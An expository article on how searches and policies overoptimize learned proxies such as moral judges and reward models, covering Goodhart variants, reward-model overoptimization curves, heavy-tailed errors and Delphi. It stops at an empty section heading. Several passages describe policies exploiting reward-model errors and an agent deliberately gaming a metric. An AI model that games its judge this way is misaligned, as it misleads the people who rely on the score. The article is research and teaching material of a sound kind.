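# Overoptimization of learned proxies for human moral judgment

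## What does it mean to test a moral principle with a learned judge?

Overoptimization begins when a search pushes up a measurable proxy for a goal so hard that the goal itself stops improving or gets worse. Here the proxy is a learned moral judge, a language model trained or prompted to predict how people would rate an act morally. Moral philosophers have long tested general principles by looking for counterexamples, and a learned judge makes it attractive to automate that search because it can rate far more imagined cases than any panel of people could read. The risk is that the search finds cases the model misjudges rather than real counterexamples to the principle.

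### The method of cases

A moral principle is a general statement of which acts are right, wrong or permitted, and it yields verdicts on particular cases. A counterexample is a case where the principle's verdict conflicts with a moral judgment that we have good reason to keep. Philosophers rely on such cases constantly. *Thinking about Cases* (Kagan, 2001) describes how they judge a theory by its implications across a range of cases, refine narrower principles against sets of cases that often differ only subtly, and treat finding a compelling counterexample as significant.

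The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logical Structure of the Method of Cases* sketches the logic of testing claims that give necessary and sufficient conditions for some property. Such a claim fails if a possible case meets the conditions but lacks the property, or has the property but doesn't meet one of the conditions. A principle that gives only a sufficient condition can fail only in the first way.

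According to one moral principle, an act is permissible whenever it produces the best total outcome. This is a form of consequentialism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines as the view that normative properties depend only on consequences. The best-known case against the principle concerns a surgeon with five patients who will die without transplants, and a healthy visitor whose organs match all five. If the surgeon kills the visitor, five people live and one dies. The principle seems to permit the killing, but almost everyone recoils from it.

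Logic alone does not settle what to do next. One can reject the principle, revise it, say by adding that the act must not violate anyone's right not to be killed, or defend it. Some defenders argue that the killing would not produce the best outcome, because it would wreck public trust in hospitals and no surgeon could be sure of getting away with it. Others attribute the revulsion to a rule against killing that nearly always serves us well but gives the wrong answer in this very unusual case. A third group argues that if the killing would save a million lives, an exceptionless ban looks worse than the principle does. Still others accept that the surgeon should kill. Brun (2017), in *Thought Experiments in Ethics*, points out that anyone who uses a case to refute an ethical claim relies on metaethical assumptions. One example is reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust principles and judgments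 to fit each other. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that neither is fixed in this process.

### One round of the search, by hand

Automating the method takes four parts: a principle, a scenario generator that proposes cases, a judge that rates the act in each case, and a selection rule that decides which cases to keep. The selection rule needs a number to work with, and the natural one is the conflict between the principle's verdict and the judge's rating. Let the judge rate acts from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Write J(x) for its rating of the act in case x, and let v(x) be +1 if the principle permits the act and −1 if it forbids it. The score is then

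s(x) = −v(x) · J(x).

A case gets the maximum score of 4 when the principle permits an act the judge rates at −4, or forbids one the judge rates at +4. The best-outcome principle only permits acts, so its score is the judge's rating with the sign reversed. The principle applies only when the act produces the best total outcome. If a scenario leaves that open, the principle gives no verdict and the case can't be scored. A person or model has to check that this condition is met, and a search can go wrong at this step, before the judge has rated anything.

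Suppose the generator proposes three cases. The first is the transplant case, with the stipulation that all five patients recover and nobody ever finds out. In the second, a health minister takes the money meant for one named girl's operation, whose photograph has been in every newspaper, and spends it on vaccines that save forty children nobody will ever identify. In the third, a night nurse smells smoke, cuts the power to the ward, breaks into a colleague's locker and smothers the flames with a coat from inside, and everyone survives. The ratings below are invented to show the arithmetic.

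| Case | Judge's rating | Conflict score | Raw human verdict | Considered judgment | Human bias | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant | −3.6 | 3.6 | −3.4 | −3.0 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Minister | −2.7 | 2.7 | −2.5 | +1.0 | −3.5 | −0.2 |
| Nurse | −3.8 | 3.8 | +2.5 | +2.5 | 0 | −6.3 |

A rule that keeps the highest-scoring case will keep the nurse's, even though she did nothing wrong, because the judge reacted to the words "kills", "breaks into" and "smothers". A good current model would probably not make such a crude mistake, but the rule would select for subtler mistakes in the same way.

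The raw human verdict is the average rating that people give a case on first reading. The considered judgment is the verdict that survives reflection, rewording and correction for known biases. Human bias is the raw verdict minus the considered judgment, and model error is the judge's rating minus the raw verdict. It follows that

judge's rating = considered judgment + human bias + model error,

and a high conflict score can come from any of the three terms. In the transplant row nearly all of it comes from a judgment that most people would stand by. The minister scores well because people care more about a girl with a face than about forty statistics, and the judge has predicted that reaction quite accurately. Only in the nurse's case is the model at fault. From the scores alone the three are indistinguishable: 3.6, 2.7 and 3.8 all look like evidence against the principle.

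People will disagree about the considered-judgment column. A utilitarian who thinks our horror at the surgeon comes from a rule misapplied to this case would write a positive number in the transplant row and count the difference as human bias. Improving the judge can't settle that dispute, because a perfect predictor of raw human verdicts would give the same rating on either view. But both sides accept that there is some gap between the two columns. Kagan remarks that everyone accepts at least a minimal error theory of moral intuitions, because nobody thinks they can never be mistaken. He also remarks that a person can have an intuition without believing it.

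A reader who denies that there are moral truths can still use the whole scheme by taking considered judgment as the standard. The question about the minister then becomes whether people would still condemn him after thinking about the forty children, and that question has an answer even if there are no moral truths. Kagan writes in realist terms, as if moral facts existed independently of our reactions to them, but he believes that roughly similar issues about the reliability of intuition arise for anti-realists too.

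### Selecting harder

The proxy score is computed from the learned judge's ratings, and the search tries to raise it. The gold standard is whatever the proxy is meant to predict. Here that means human ratings, though some experiments use a larger model in place of people. Because these human ratings are usually raw verdicts, a search can score perfectly on its gold standard and still return the minister.

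The simplest selection rule is best-of-n: draw n candidates from the generator and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The round above was best-of-three. To say how hard a search has selected, researchers use the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected outputs have moved from what the generator would produce unselected. Its unit is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms. For best-of-n the calculation is short. Give each case a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the generator's output that it outscores. Without selection u is uniform. If there are no ties, the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected cases gives

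KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Best-of-three sampling comes to 0.43 nats, best-of-100 to about 3.6, and best-of-10,000 to about 8.2. Each tenfold increase in samples adds roughly 2.3 nats. The same measure applies to a generator trained against the judge, so researchers can compare the two kinds of pressure on one scale.

Goodhart's law is the general reason to worry about such pressure. In Charles Goodhart's original wording, an observed pattern in data "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it to control the outcome. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes this wording and distinguishes four mechanisms. In the regressional mechanism, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting the highest proxy value also selects for noise, and the winner's true value is predictably lower than its score. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that this is unavoidable with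 an inexact measure. In the extremal mechanism, selection moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as when a search drifts towards scenarios unlike any in the judge's training. These two mechanisms require only selection. The causal mechanism requires someone to intervene on the system and so change what connects proxy and goal, and the adversarial mechanism requires another agent with its own goals. Experiments are needed to find out how much damage these mechanisms do in practice, and whether the gold score only lags behind the proxy or actually falls.

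### Machines that write the cases

Language models could already supply controlled moral dilemmas in 2024. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) used a causal template that sets three features of each case: whether the harm is a means to the good outcome or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent acts or fails to prevent it. GPT-4 filled in the agent, the act, the good, the harm and the outside cause, and the pipeline combined these into a story. With two settings for each feature, every scenario has eight versions, so 50 scenarios gave 400 items. In one scenario, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, which would temporarily deprive residents of a recreational space they love. In one version, the loss would not happen without her; in another, a city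 mandate would cause it anyway; in a third, her colleague renovates the park and Noor does not intervene.

This gives more control over the cases than free generation does, but the control is incomplete in ways that matter for counterexample search. GPT-4 could not reliably tell means from side effects when it wrote both at once, so the team had to generate them separately and supervise that stage by hand. Otherwise, a principle that depends on the distinction would have been tested on mislabeled cases. The 100 people who rated 80 of the items found harm less permissible when it was a means and when it was avoidable, but the effects were weak, and the contrast between acting and omitting did not match the prediction. Fränken and colleagues suspect that readers assumed facts the cases did not state, such as that someone else would renovate the park if Noor did not. Tests of the best-outcome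 principle have the same problem, because a reader who doubts that the surgeon will get away with it is rating a different case from the one written.

The team also limited this experiment to mild harms and mild goods, because earlier work had found that severe harm can overshadow the other effects. A search that rewards low ratings would instead favor the most severe harm it could find. *Procedural Dilemma Generation* has a generator and judges but no selection rule, so it does not favor cases with high or low ratings.

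Some newer systems search for cases where a rule fails. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had a language model take a written rule for robots, invent a scenario that "breaks" it, amend the rule to cover the scenario, and repeat until it found no more. For example, Isaac Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being. A robot that follows it strictly might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, so the amended rule requires it to minimize harm instead. After amendment, one machine-written set of rules agreed with human labels of which instructions are undesirable 80.6% of the time, up from 68.7%. This is decent evidence that the amended rules were better, but much weaker evidence about the individual counterexamples, because a language model decided what counted as breaking a rule, and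 people labelled only 35 of the 200 actions in the evaluation set that the process produced.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) works on a much larger scale. It uses over 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values in model specifications, the documents where developers set out how their models should behave, and measures how much twelve models disagree in their responses. Violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times more frequent where the models disagreed most, so disagreement does find weak spots in the text. But a conflict between two written principles is different from a conflict between a principle and a human moral judgment, and this method would miss a mistake that all twelve models share.

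Counterexamples to faulty computer programs avoid this problem because running the code shows whether they work. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) asked models for inputs that make incorrect solutions to programming problems fail. The models often failed to find one, even when given a correct solution. The paper leaves claims in natural language, which no program can check in this way, to future research.

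No published system seems to run the whole search on a moral principle, with a learned moral judge and strong selection on its ratings. The closest work, *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026), tests definitions instead. It began with simple definitions of 20 concepts, including lying, cheating and friendship. One instance of a model repeatedly proposed counterexamples, and another repaired the definition after each one. In the longest chains of revisions, the definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average, and their accuracy, as rated by Claude Opus 4.5, stopped rising after the second round.

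The two authors and three philosophy graduate students then checked 60 counterexamples that Opus had both written and judged. Opus accepted 60% of them, and the human raters accepted 32% on average. In 96 of the 108 individual disagreements, the human said no and Opus said yes, so a human rejected a little over half of what Opus accepted. One such counterexample held that children's make-believe without fixed rules is a game. Opus agreed, appealing to developmental psychologists and game theorists, but four of the five raters said it is not a game. The raters did not agree especially well with each other either. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, was 0.42 between Opus and their majority verdict, and ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of humans. Opus's judgments therefore tracked something real about which counterexamples are good, but leaned strongly towards yes. This lean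 appeared without any search for counterexamples that Opus would rate highly, since each chain used the only one it was given.

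## What happens when a learned reward model is optimized hard, and why?

Most of what researchers know about optimizing against learned models of human approval comes from work on reward models. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of outputs, and developers then use its score to train another model or to pick among that model's outputs. A learned moral judge is the same kind of model, limited to moral questions. As optimization raises a reward model's score, the gold rating usually rises too at first, then more slowly, and in several experiments it eventually falls.

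### People as the gold standard

In an early test, real people supplied the gold ratings. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts. Hired labelers read two summaries of the same post and picked the better one, about 65,000 times over the whole project, and a reward model learned to predict the picks. It gives each summary a number r and takes the probability that a labeler prefers summary A to summary B to be

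σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 points means that labelers should pick A about 88% of the time.

The team then applied reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that highly scored outputs become more likely. They subtracted a penalty from each summary's score that grows as the model being trained, called the policy, moves away from its starting version. The average penalty is proportional to the KL divergence between the two. They weakened the penalty in steps to produce a series of policies that had optimized the same reward model increasingly hard, then asked labelers to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

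Labelers preferred the lightly optimized summaries to those from the starting policy. With more optimization, their approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences. One policy had moved 250 nats from its starting point, while the two that the team kept as final models had moved 18 and 14.

Careless labeling is an unlikely explanation, since the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The reward model in this test was an earlier version with 1.3 billion parameters, but a later one with 6.7 billion had the kind of flaw that an optimizer can exploit. When labelers made small edits to improve a summary, the later model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a second group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the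 edits made the summary shorter, those figures fell to 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for people. The model was close to human accuracy on average but biased toward longer summaries, so a policy trained on its score is rewarded for length. Stiennon and colleagues limited this effect by capping summaries at 48 tokens, or word fragments, but length still explained about a third of the larger policy's advantage over a model trained only to imitate human summaries.

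A proxy can also become less accurate without anyone optimizing it. ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap with a reference summary, agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from the imitation models. On summaries from the policy trained with human feedback, it agreed about 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the reward models still agreed with labelers 62% of the time. When the team used best-of-n to select summaries, human approval peaked sooner with ROUGE than with the reward models, and at a much lower level.

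### The curves

Tracing such a decline in detail takes far more human ratings than a team can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human raters with a "gold" model, a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy answered a broad range of prompts, and in each of 100,000 pairs of answers, the gold model labeled the one it scored higher as better. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the other 10,000 for validation. They then optimized the policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. They acknowledge that this design leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really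 want.

They set the average gold score of the unoptimized policy to zero and measured gains in standard deviations of the gold score. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold gain R follows

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization reduces the gain. For best-of-n, KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n as before. The square root makes sense because the highest of n draws from a bell curve lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, which for large n is close to √(2·KL). Selection on a perfect measure would therefore make the gold score rise roughly linearly with d, and the β term bends that line down. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very light optimization, but the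 alternatives that Gao and colleagues tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

Take α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. These values are illustrative, not fitted to any experiment.

| Candidates n | KL (nats) | d | Gold gain R(d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| about 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
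| about 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), with height α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that distance. In this example the first ten candidates bring most of the benefit. Someone who goes on to 1,000 loses only 5% of the peak gain and would hardly notice, since the proxy score is still rising. At 60,000 candidates, a third of the peak gain is lost. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and the gain returns to zero at e ≈ 2.7 times that distance, but α and β take different values there, so the numbers above don't apply.

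Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had seen data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. It still fit when they extended the data to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, which is stronger evidence than a fit to data they had already seen. But this test added only about 4 nats, and the return to zero at 16 nats in the table is well beyond their best-of-n measurements.

The curves are also averages over many questions. On a single question, the gold score can drop abruptly and then recover with more selection. Gao and colleagues list the answers that a proxy with 12 million parameters selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten candidates it selected "A sponge", which has a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 it selected an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, which has a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. From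 30,000 it selected an answer about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55. The gold model thus scored the pothole answer higher than the sponge, which most people who know the riddle would not.

### What changes the curve

Larger proxies helped. In best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every proxy size and only β shrank as proxies grew. More training comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced the gap between gold and proxy scores, though less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693. A proxy's loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, but 0.655 after one pass over 8,000.

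Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, did not exploit the proxy faster than a smaller one, though they compared only two sizes. The larger policy started with a better gold score and had less to gain. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller policy's, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

The KL penalty, which developers commonly use to keep a policy near its starting point, brought no measurable gain over stopping training early. At a given KL distance, it raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. They also advise against using KL to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, although it puts both on one scale. Best-of-n searches close to the original policy, while reinforcement learning changes the policy at every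 step and moves much further in KL for the same improvement. When gold score is plotted against proxy score, the two methods look similar, though reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher gold peak.

Evidence is mixed on whether a proxy's accuracy on a fixed test set predicts how much optimization it can take. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that it does, since proxies with equal validation loss held up about equally well, whether the loss came from more data or from more parameters. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found evidence against it in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They studied language models that write out a verdict on which of two stories is better, which is closer to how a learned moral judge is likely to work. Their gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, which agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They trained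 some judges to imitate it by answering only A or B, and others to reason first. The reasoning judges matched the gold labels more often at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy with the higher peak gold score had trained against an answer-only judge.

In one comparison, a more accurate judge led to a worse policy after long optimization. Training raised the accuracy of a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters from 60.0% to 83.2%. A policy optimized against the trained judge rose to a gold rating of 803 on an Elo scale, like the one used in chess, and then fell to 501. At the same step, a policy optimized against the judge before that training was at 542. The trained judge did give the higher peak, so its accuracy helped earlier in optimization. Raychev and colleagues changed the training method along with the answer format, so reasoning itself may not have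 caused the fall, and a smaller check with a different gold judge was inconclusive.

### Why the gold rating lags, and why it falls

All four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish could in principle be at work in these curves. Regression to the mean is the simplest. Suppose the proxy score P is the gold rating G plus an error Z that has nothing to do with G. If both follow a bell curve, the average gold rating of outputs with proxy score p is

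E[G | P = p] = E[G] + (p − E[G] − E[Z]) · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(Z)).

Gao and colleagues prove this, along with an approximate version for errors that stay within a narrow range. The fraction at the end is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from differences in gold rating. If the gold ratings have variance 3 and the errors have variance 1, the fraction is 3/4, so an output that scores 2 points above the average proxy score is on average 1.5 points above the average gold rating, and the other half point comes from error.

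The fraction is positive however large the errors are. A noisier proxy therefore flattens the line, but the gold rating still rises with the proxy score. In Gao and colleagues' curves, this kind of error affects only the straight-line part, making α smaller than the slope of the proxy score and adding nothing to β. Their gold scores did fall, so either the errors had some other distribution or another mechanism was at work.

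Part of this conclusion holds without assuming normal distributions. Best-of-n selects the output with the highest proxy score. If the error is independent of the gold rating, an output with a higher gold rating is always at least as likely to be selected, so selection can't lower the average gold rating. Independent error can still remove all the benefit of selection, but selection makes outputs worse on average only if the errors favor bad outputs.

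Gao and colleagues think that the extremal mechanism, failure outside the training distribution, causes most of the fall. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn that longer is better without limit, and hard selection then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. OpenAI had seen optimized policies do this in other experiments. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes of such failures. The proxy may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, or the relationship itself may change, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. More data from the same narrow range can improve the fit within that range but can't reveal that the relationship changes outside it. On this account, β measures how badly the proxy fails away from its training data, which would explain why β shrinks as proxies get larger.

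The effects of misleading correlations are harder to tell apart from those of noise. Suppose informative answers tend to be long, and labelers care only about the information. A proxy that rewards length will predict their choices quite well, but a search that selects for length will find padded answers. Gao and colleagues classify this as the causal mechanism and expect it to look like regression in their data. Strictly, that mechanism requires an intervention, such as a teacher training pupils in test-taking, which weakens the link between their scores and their knowledge. Manheim and Garrabrant classify choosing among finished answers based on a mistaken causal theory as regression or as an extremal failure.

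In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model of deliberate manipulation, an agent knows which error term the regulator's metric contains and ties its own goal to it. The error and the goal look unrelated in ordinary cases, but when the regulator selects for high values of the metric, it also selects for large errors, and so for what the agent wanted. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see this in their 2022 experiments because their models were too weak to do it. They warn that their fitted curves may not hold for models that can, which is a serious reservation about applying the curves to the much more capable models of 2026.

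### Errors with heavy tails

The bell-curve assumption excludes heavy-tailed errors, which are dangerous largely regardless of their average size. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential rate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference) proves that if a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed and the gold ratings are not, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy score with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, while their gold rating stays at about the starting level.

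When a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average proxy score while staying close to the original policy by leaving nearly all outputs alone and producing extreme errors slightly more often. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³. A policy that steers 1% of its outputs into errors above 1,000 raises its average score by more than 10 points, with a KL divergence from the original policy of only about 0.15 nats. Steering one output in 100,000 into errors above a million raises the average by at least as much, with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If the chance of an error larger than t were instead e⁻ᵗ, either change would require about 10 nats. A limit on KL divergence therefore does almost nothing to restrain the policy when the tail is heavy, though it does restrain it when the tail is light.

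Selection by a threshold has the same weakness. If someone keeps only outputs that score above t, and the errors are independent of the gold rating and have sufficiently heavy tails, the average gold rating of the kept outputs falls back to the average over all outputs as t grows. This happens because the highest-scoring outputs are then those with very large errors, and their quality is ordinary. Here noise alone makes the average gold rating rise and then fall, which the variance formula rules out only for normal or small errors. If the independent errors instead have sufficiently light tails, the average gold rating grows without limit as t rises, provided that gold ratings have no upper bound.

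Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by a chat model but were ambiguous on random strings of tokens. The smaller model's scores on random strings looked roughly normal. The team also searched directly for inputs with extreme scores. If a policy produced the highest-scoring input they found 1% of the time, it would have moved more than 13 nats for an average gain of around 0.02 points. These tests gave no sign that optimizing against either model would be catastrophic, but they measured the tails of the score rather than of the error, and no search can cover every possible text. Kwa and colleagues add that a bounded score prevents such a catastrophe altogether. For example, a judge that rates acts from −4 to +4 can never be wrong by more than 8 points.

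If reward models have light tails, heavy-tailed noise probably doesn't explain the shape of Gao and colleagues' curves. Kwa and colleagues think that the errors there depended on the gold rating. People may dislike the same features that earn undeserved high scores. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations, such as heavier tails in OpenAI's own models.

Dependence between a proxy's errors and the gold ratings can do harm even when the proxy is right on average at every level of quality. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, gold ratings follow a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except for outputs with gold ratings between −1 and 1, where it adds an error with mean zero and variance 4. Outputs that the proxy scores above 1 have an average gold rating of about 0.74, but those it scores above 3 average only about 0.34. The highest scores go mostly to mediocre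 outputs because only those can be overrated. Kwa and colleagues state that the average gold rating approaches zero as the score threshold rises. A direct calculation shows that it instead climbs slowly back towards 1, the upper edge of the noisy range. Their point still holds, because the average remains capped, whereas with independent errors it would have kept growing.

### How much optimization the data can support

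None of this tells a searcher where to stop. Intuitively, a proxy that has learned from more comparisons should tolerate more selection, but Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the attainable gold gain grows roughly as

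√(min{log M, K}).

The scarcer resource, selection or data, sets the limit. Adding data doesn't help while K is small, and once K has passed log M, further selection doesn't help either.

Aouad and colleagues model the task as choosing from a collection of responses whose gold ratings are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of the responses is relevant. The first limit is that a policy within K nats of a starting policy that contains no information about the ratings can raise the average gold rating by at most σ√(2K). The second limit comes from the number of comparisons. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and they carry no information about any others. Even choosing the best of those relevant responses would gain no more than σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), because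 the maximum of a set of normal draws grows that slowly with the size of the set. They also construct a set of comparisons and a proxy whose gain grows as the square root of min{K, log(p√(2M))}, which for large budgets is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit. The law keeps the same form when the labels contain random mistakes of the kind assumed in the reward-model formula.

This theory predicts a ceiling on the gold rating but does not explain why the rating then falls. In the theory, a response's proxy score is the best estimate of its gold rating given the comparisons, so the average proxy score of the responses a policy selects equals their average gold rating. Such a proxy cannot be overoptimized, and the gold rating would stay flat after reaching the ceiling. Any decline must therefore occur because real proxies fall short of this ideal estimate.

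Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 user prompts, paired them off, and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then ran best-of-n for many values of n on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest gold gain that each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in those peaks across ten amounts of data, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The pattern also held for the larger proxies, for a softer selection rule that imitates reinforcement learning, and when random noise had changed a third of the labels, although the noise reduced the variance explained to about 95%.

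So returns to data diminish steeply. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by 40%. The evidence for the square root is weaker. A line in plain log M explained 99.0% of the variance for the smallest proxy and fit slightly better than the square root when labels were noisy. The square root was clearly better only for the larger proxies with clean labels. The larger datasets also had more prompts but always 300 comparisons per prompt, so the experiment can't separate the value of more comparisons from the value of more varied ones. A smooth curve that starts at 600 comparisons is also hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' threshold of 2,000, though that threshold may have been specific to their older models.

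It follows that the KL budget K should grow like log(pM). A smaller budget misses possible gains, and a larger one risks overoptimization. In best-of-n, KL is close to ln n − 1, so the number of candidates can grow in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. With 100,000 comparisons and a p of 1%, chosen for illustration, setting K equal to log(pM) gives 6.9 nats, or about 2,700 candidates.

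That figure is much less certain than it looks. No one knows p for a real task, and the law doesn't specify constant factors, which can change n greatly because n is exponential in K. The budget the explicit construction can use grows with log(p√(2M)), which here is 1.5 nats, or about 11 candidates. Aouad and colleagues fitted the height of the gold peak but not the value of K at which it occurs, so the rule comes from the theory rather than their measurements. They name human preferences and real policy training as the next things to test.

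## How closely do model verdicts match human verdicts?

How much selection a learned moral judge can withstand depends partly on how often it is wrong before selection starts. In an early study, Dillion and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 464 scenarios from published psychology studies, from mild acts such as yelling at a server to severe ones such as harming another person. Its ratings correlated with people's average ratings at r = 0.95, where 1 would mean that the two lay exactly on a rising straight line, suggesting that its errors were small. The agreement held across ages and genders, and some researchers took it as a reason to let models stand in for human participants, at least in simple scenario-based tasks. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) describe this result, test it and reach the opposite conclusion.

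### A model trained on moral verdicts

Unlike GPT-3.5, Delphi was trained specifically to make moral judgments. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) took an 11-billion-parameter language model that already had some training in commonsense questions and trained it further on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, compiled from existing datasets. Many of the situations came from Reddit forums and an advice column, and crowdworkers supplied the judgments. Given a phrase such as "ignoring a phone call from my friend", Delphi returns a class (positive, negative, or discretionary, meaning up to the person) and a short verdict such as "it's rude".

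Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi was right 92.8% of the time on new examples, while GPT-3 reached 82.8% with 30 examples in its prompt. These figures equal the averages of two human checks, in which three crowdworkers voted on whether a model's written verdict was plausible. Finding a verdict plausible is a weaker test than reaching the same verdict independently. Delphi matched the crowdworkers' own choice among three classes 80.4% of the time, compared with 40.6% for always choosing the most common class.

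The new examples also came from the same datasets as the training examples. One of these datasets excludes, by design, divisive questions such as mercy killing, which moral philosophers argue about. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 further situations in which added context changes the verdict, and Delphi got 88.7% of those right, against 75.4% for GPT-3 at its best. Delphi could therefore take some account of context, but not reliably. It rated practicing the drums okay at 12:15 pm and rude at 12:30 pm. It rated torturing a cat in secret cruel, but doing it "if others don't see it" okay, and it also rated genocide okay "if it creates jobs". Jiang and colleagues observe that a harmless phrase that usually accompanies good acts could flip Delphi's verdict on a terrible one.

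### The objection to averaging

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to the whole project, however accurate the model. They argue that a moral question has no answer anyone can check, unlike the weight of an ox, which the average of many guesses came very close to in a well-known contest. The average of moral opinions often reflects only the status quo. Hostility to Roma people is widespread in Europe, and in some areas most people share it, so a model trained on judgments collected there could inherit it. Talat and colleagues believe that moral views improve through open dispute, which a model's verdicts cut short.

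Some of Talat and colleagues' objections concern the data. Delphi's inputs are snippets with almost no context, even though people can choose differently when they read a dilemma than when they face it in virtual reality. The data also mixes different kinds of judgment. For example, Delphi answers "it's bad" when someone allergic to soy drinks soy milk, which is sound medical advice but hardly a moral verdict. Talat and colleagues also argue that a system that calls acts wrong can't be purely descriptive, because calling an act wrong is prescriptive.

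In a later version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues respond to several of these points. They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which reports what people in different countries believe without endorsing it, and they reject any use of Delphi as a moral authority. Talat and colleagues had argued that conflicting judgments can't add up to a coherent ethics. Jiang and colleagues answer that reflective equilibrium always begins with conflicting judgments and works towards consistent principles. They add that someone who believes in moral truths could see averaging people's judgments as a way to approach those truths, just as averaging many guesses can approximate the number of marbles in a jar.

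The marble comparison is the weakest of these replies. Averaging cancels errors that fall on both sides of the truth, but it doesn't remove a prejudice the raters share, however many raters there are. Jiang and colleagues concede elsewhere in the paper that a model built only from crowdsourced judgments takes on the crowd's biases and needs correction from general principles of justice. The survey comparison is stronger, and it is enough to defend a learned judge used only to predict raw human verdicts. Someone who cites the judge's rating as evidence against a principle needs a further argument, because they are assuming we have good reason to keep the predicted verdict. Talat and colleagues' objection applies to that assumption even if the prediction is perfect.

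Averages also make counterexamples harder to interpret, because a rating near zero may mean that nobody minds the act, or that half the raters find it admirable and half find it appalling.

### Small changes in wording, large changes in meaning

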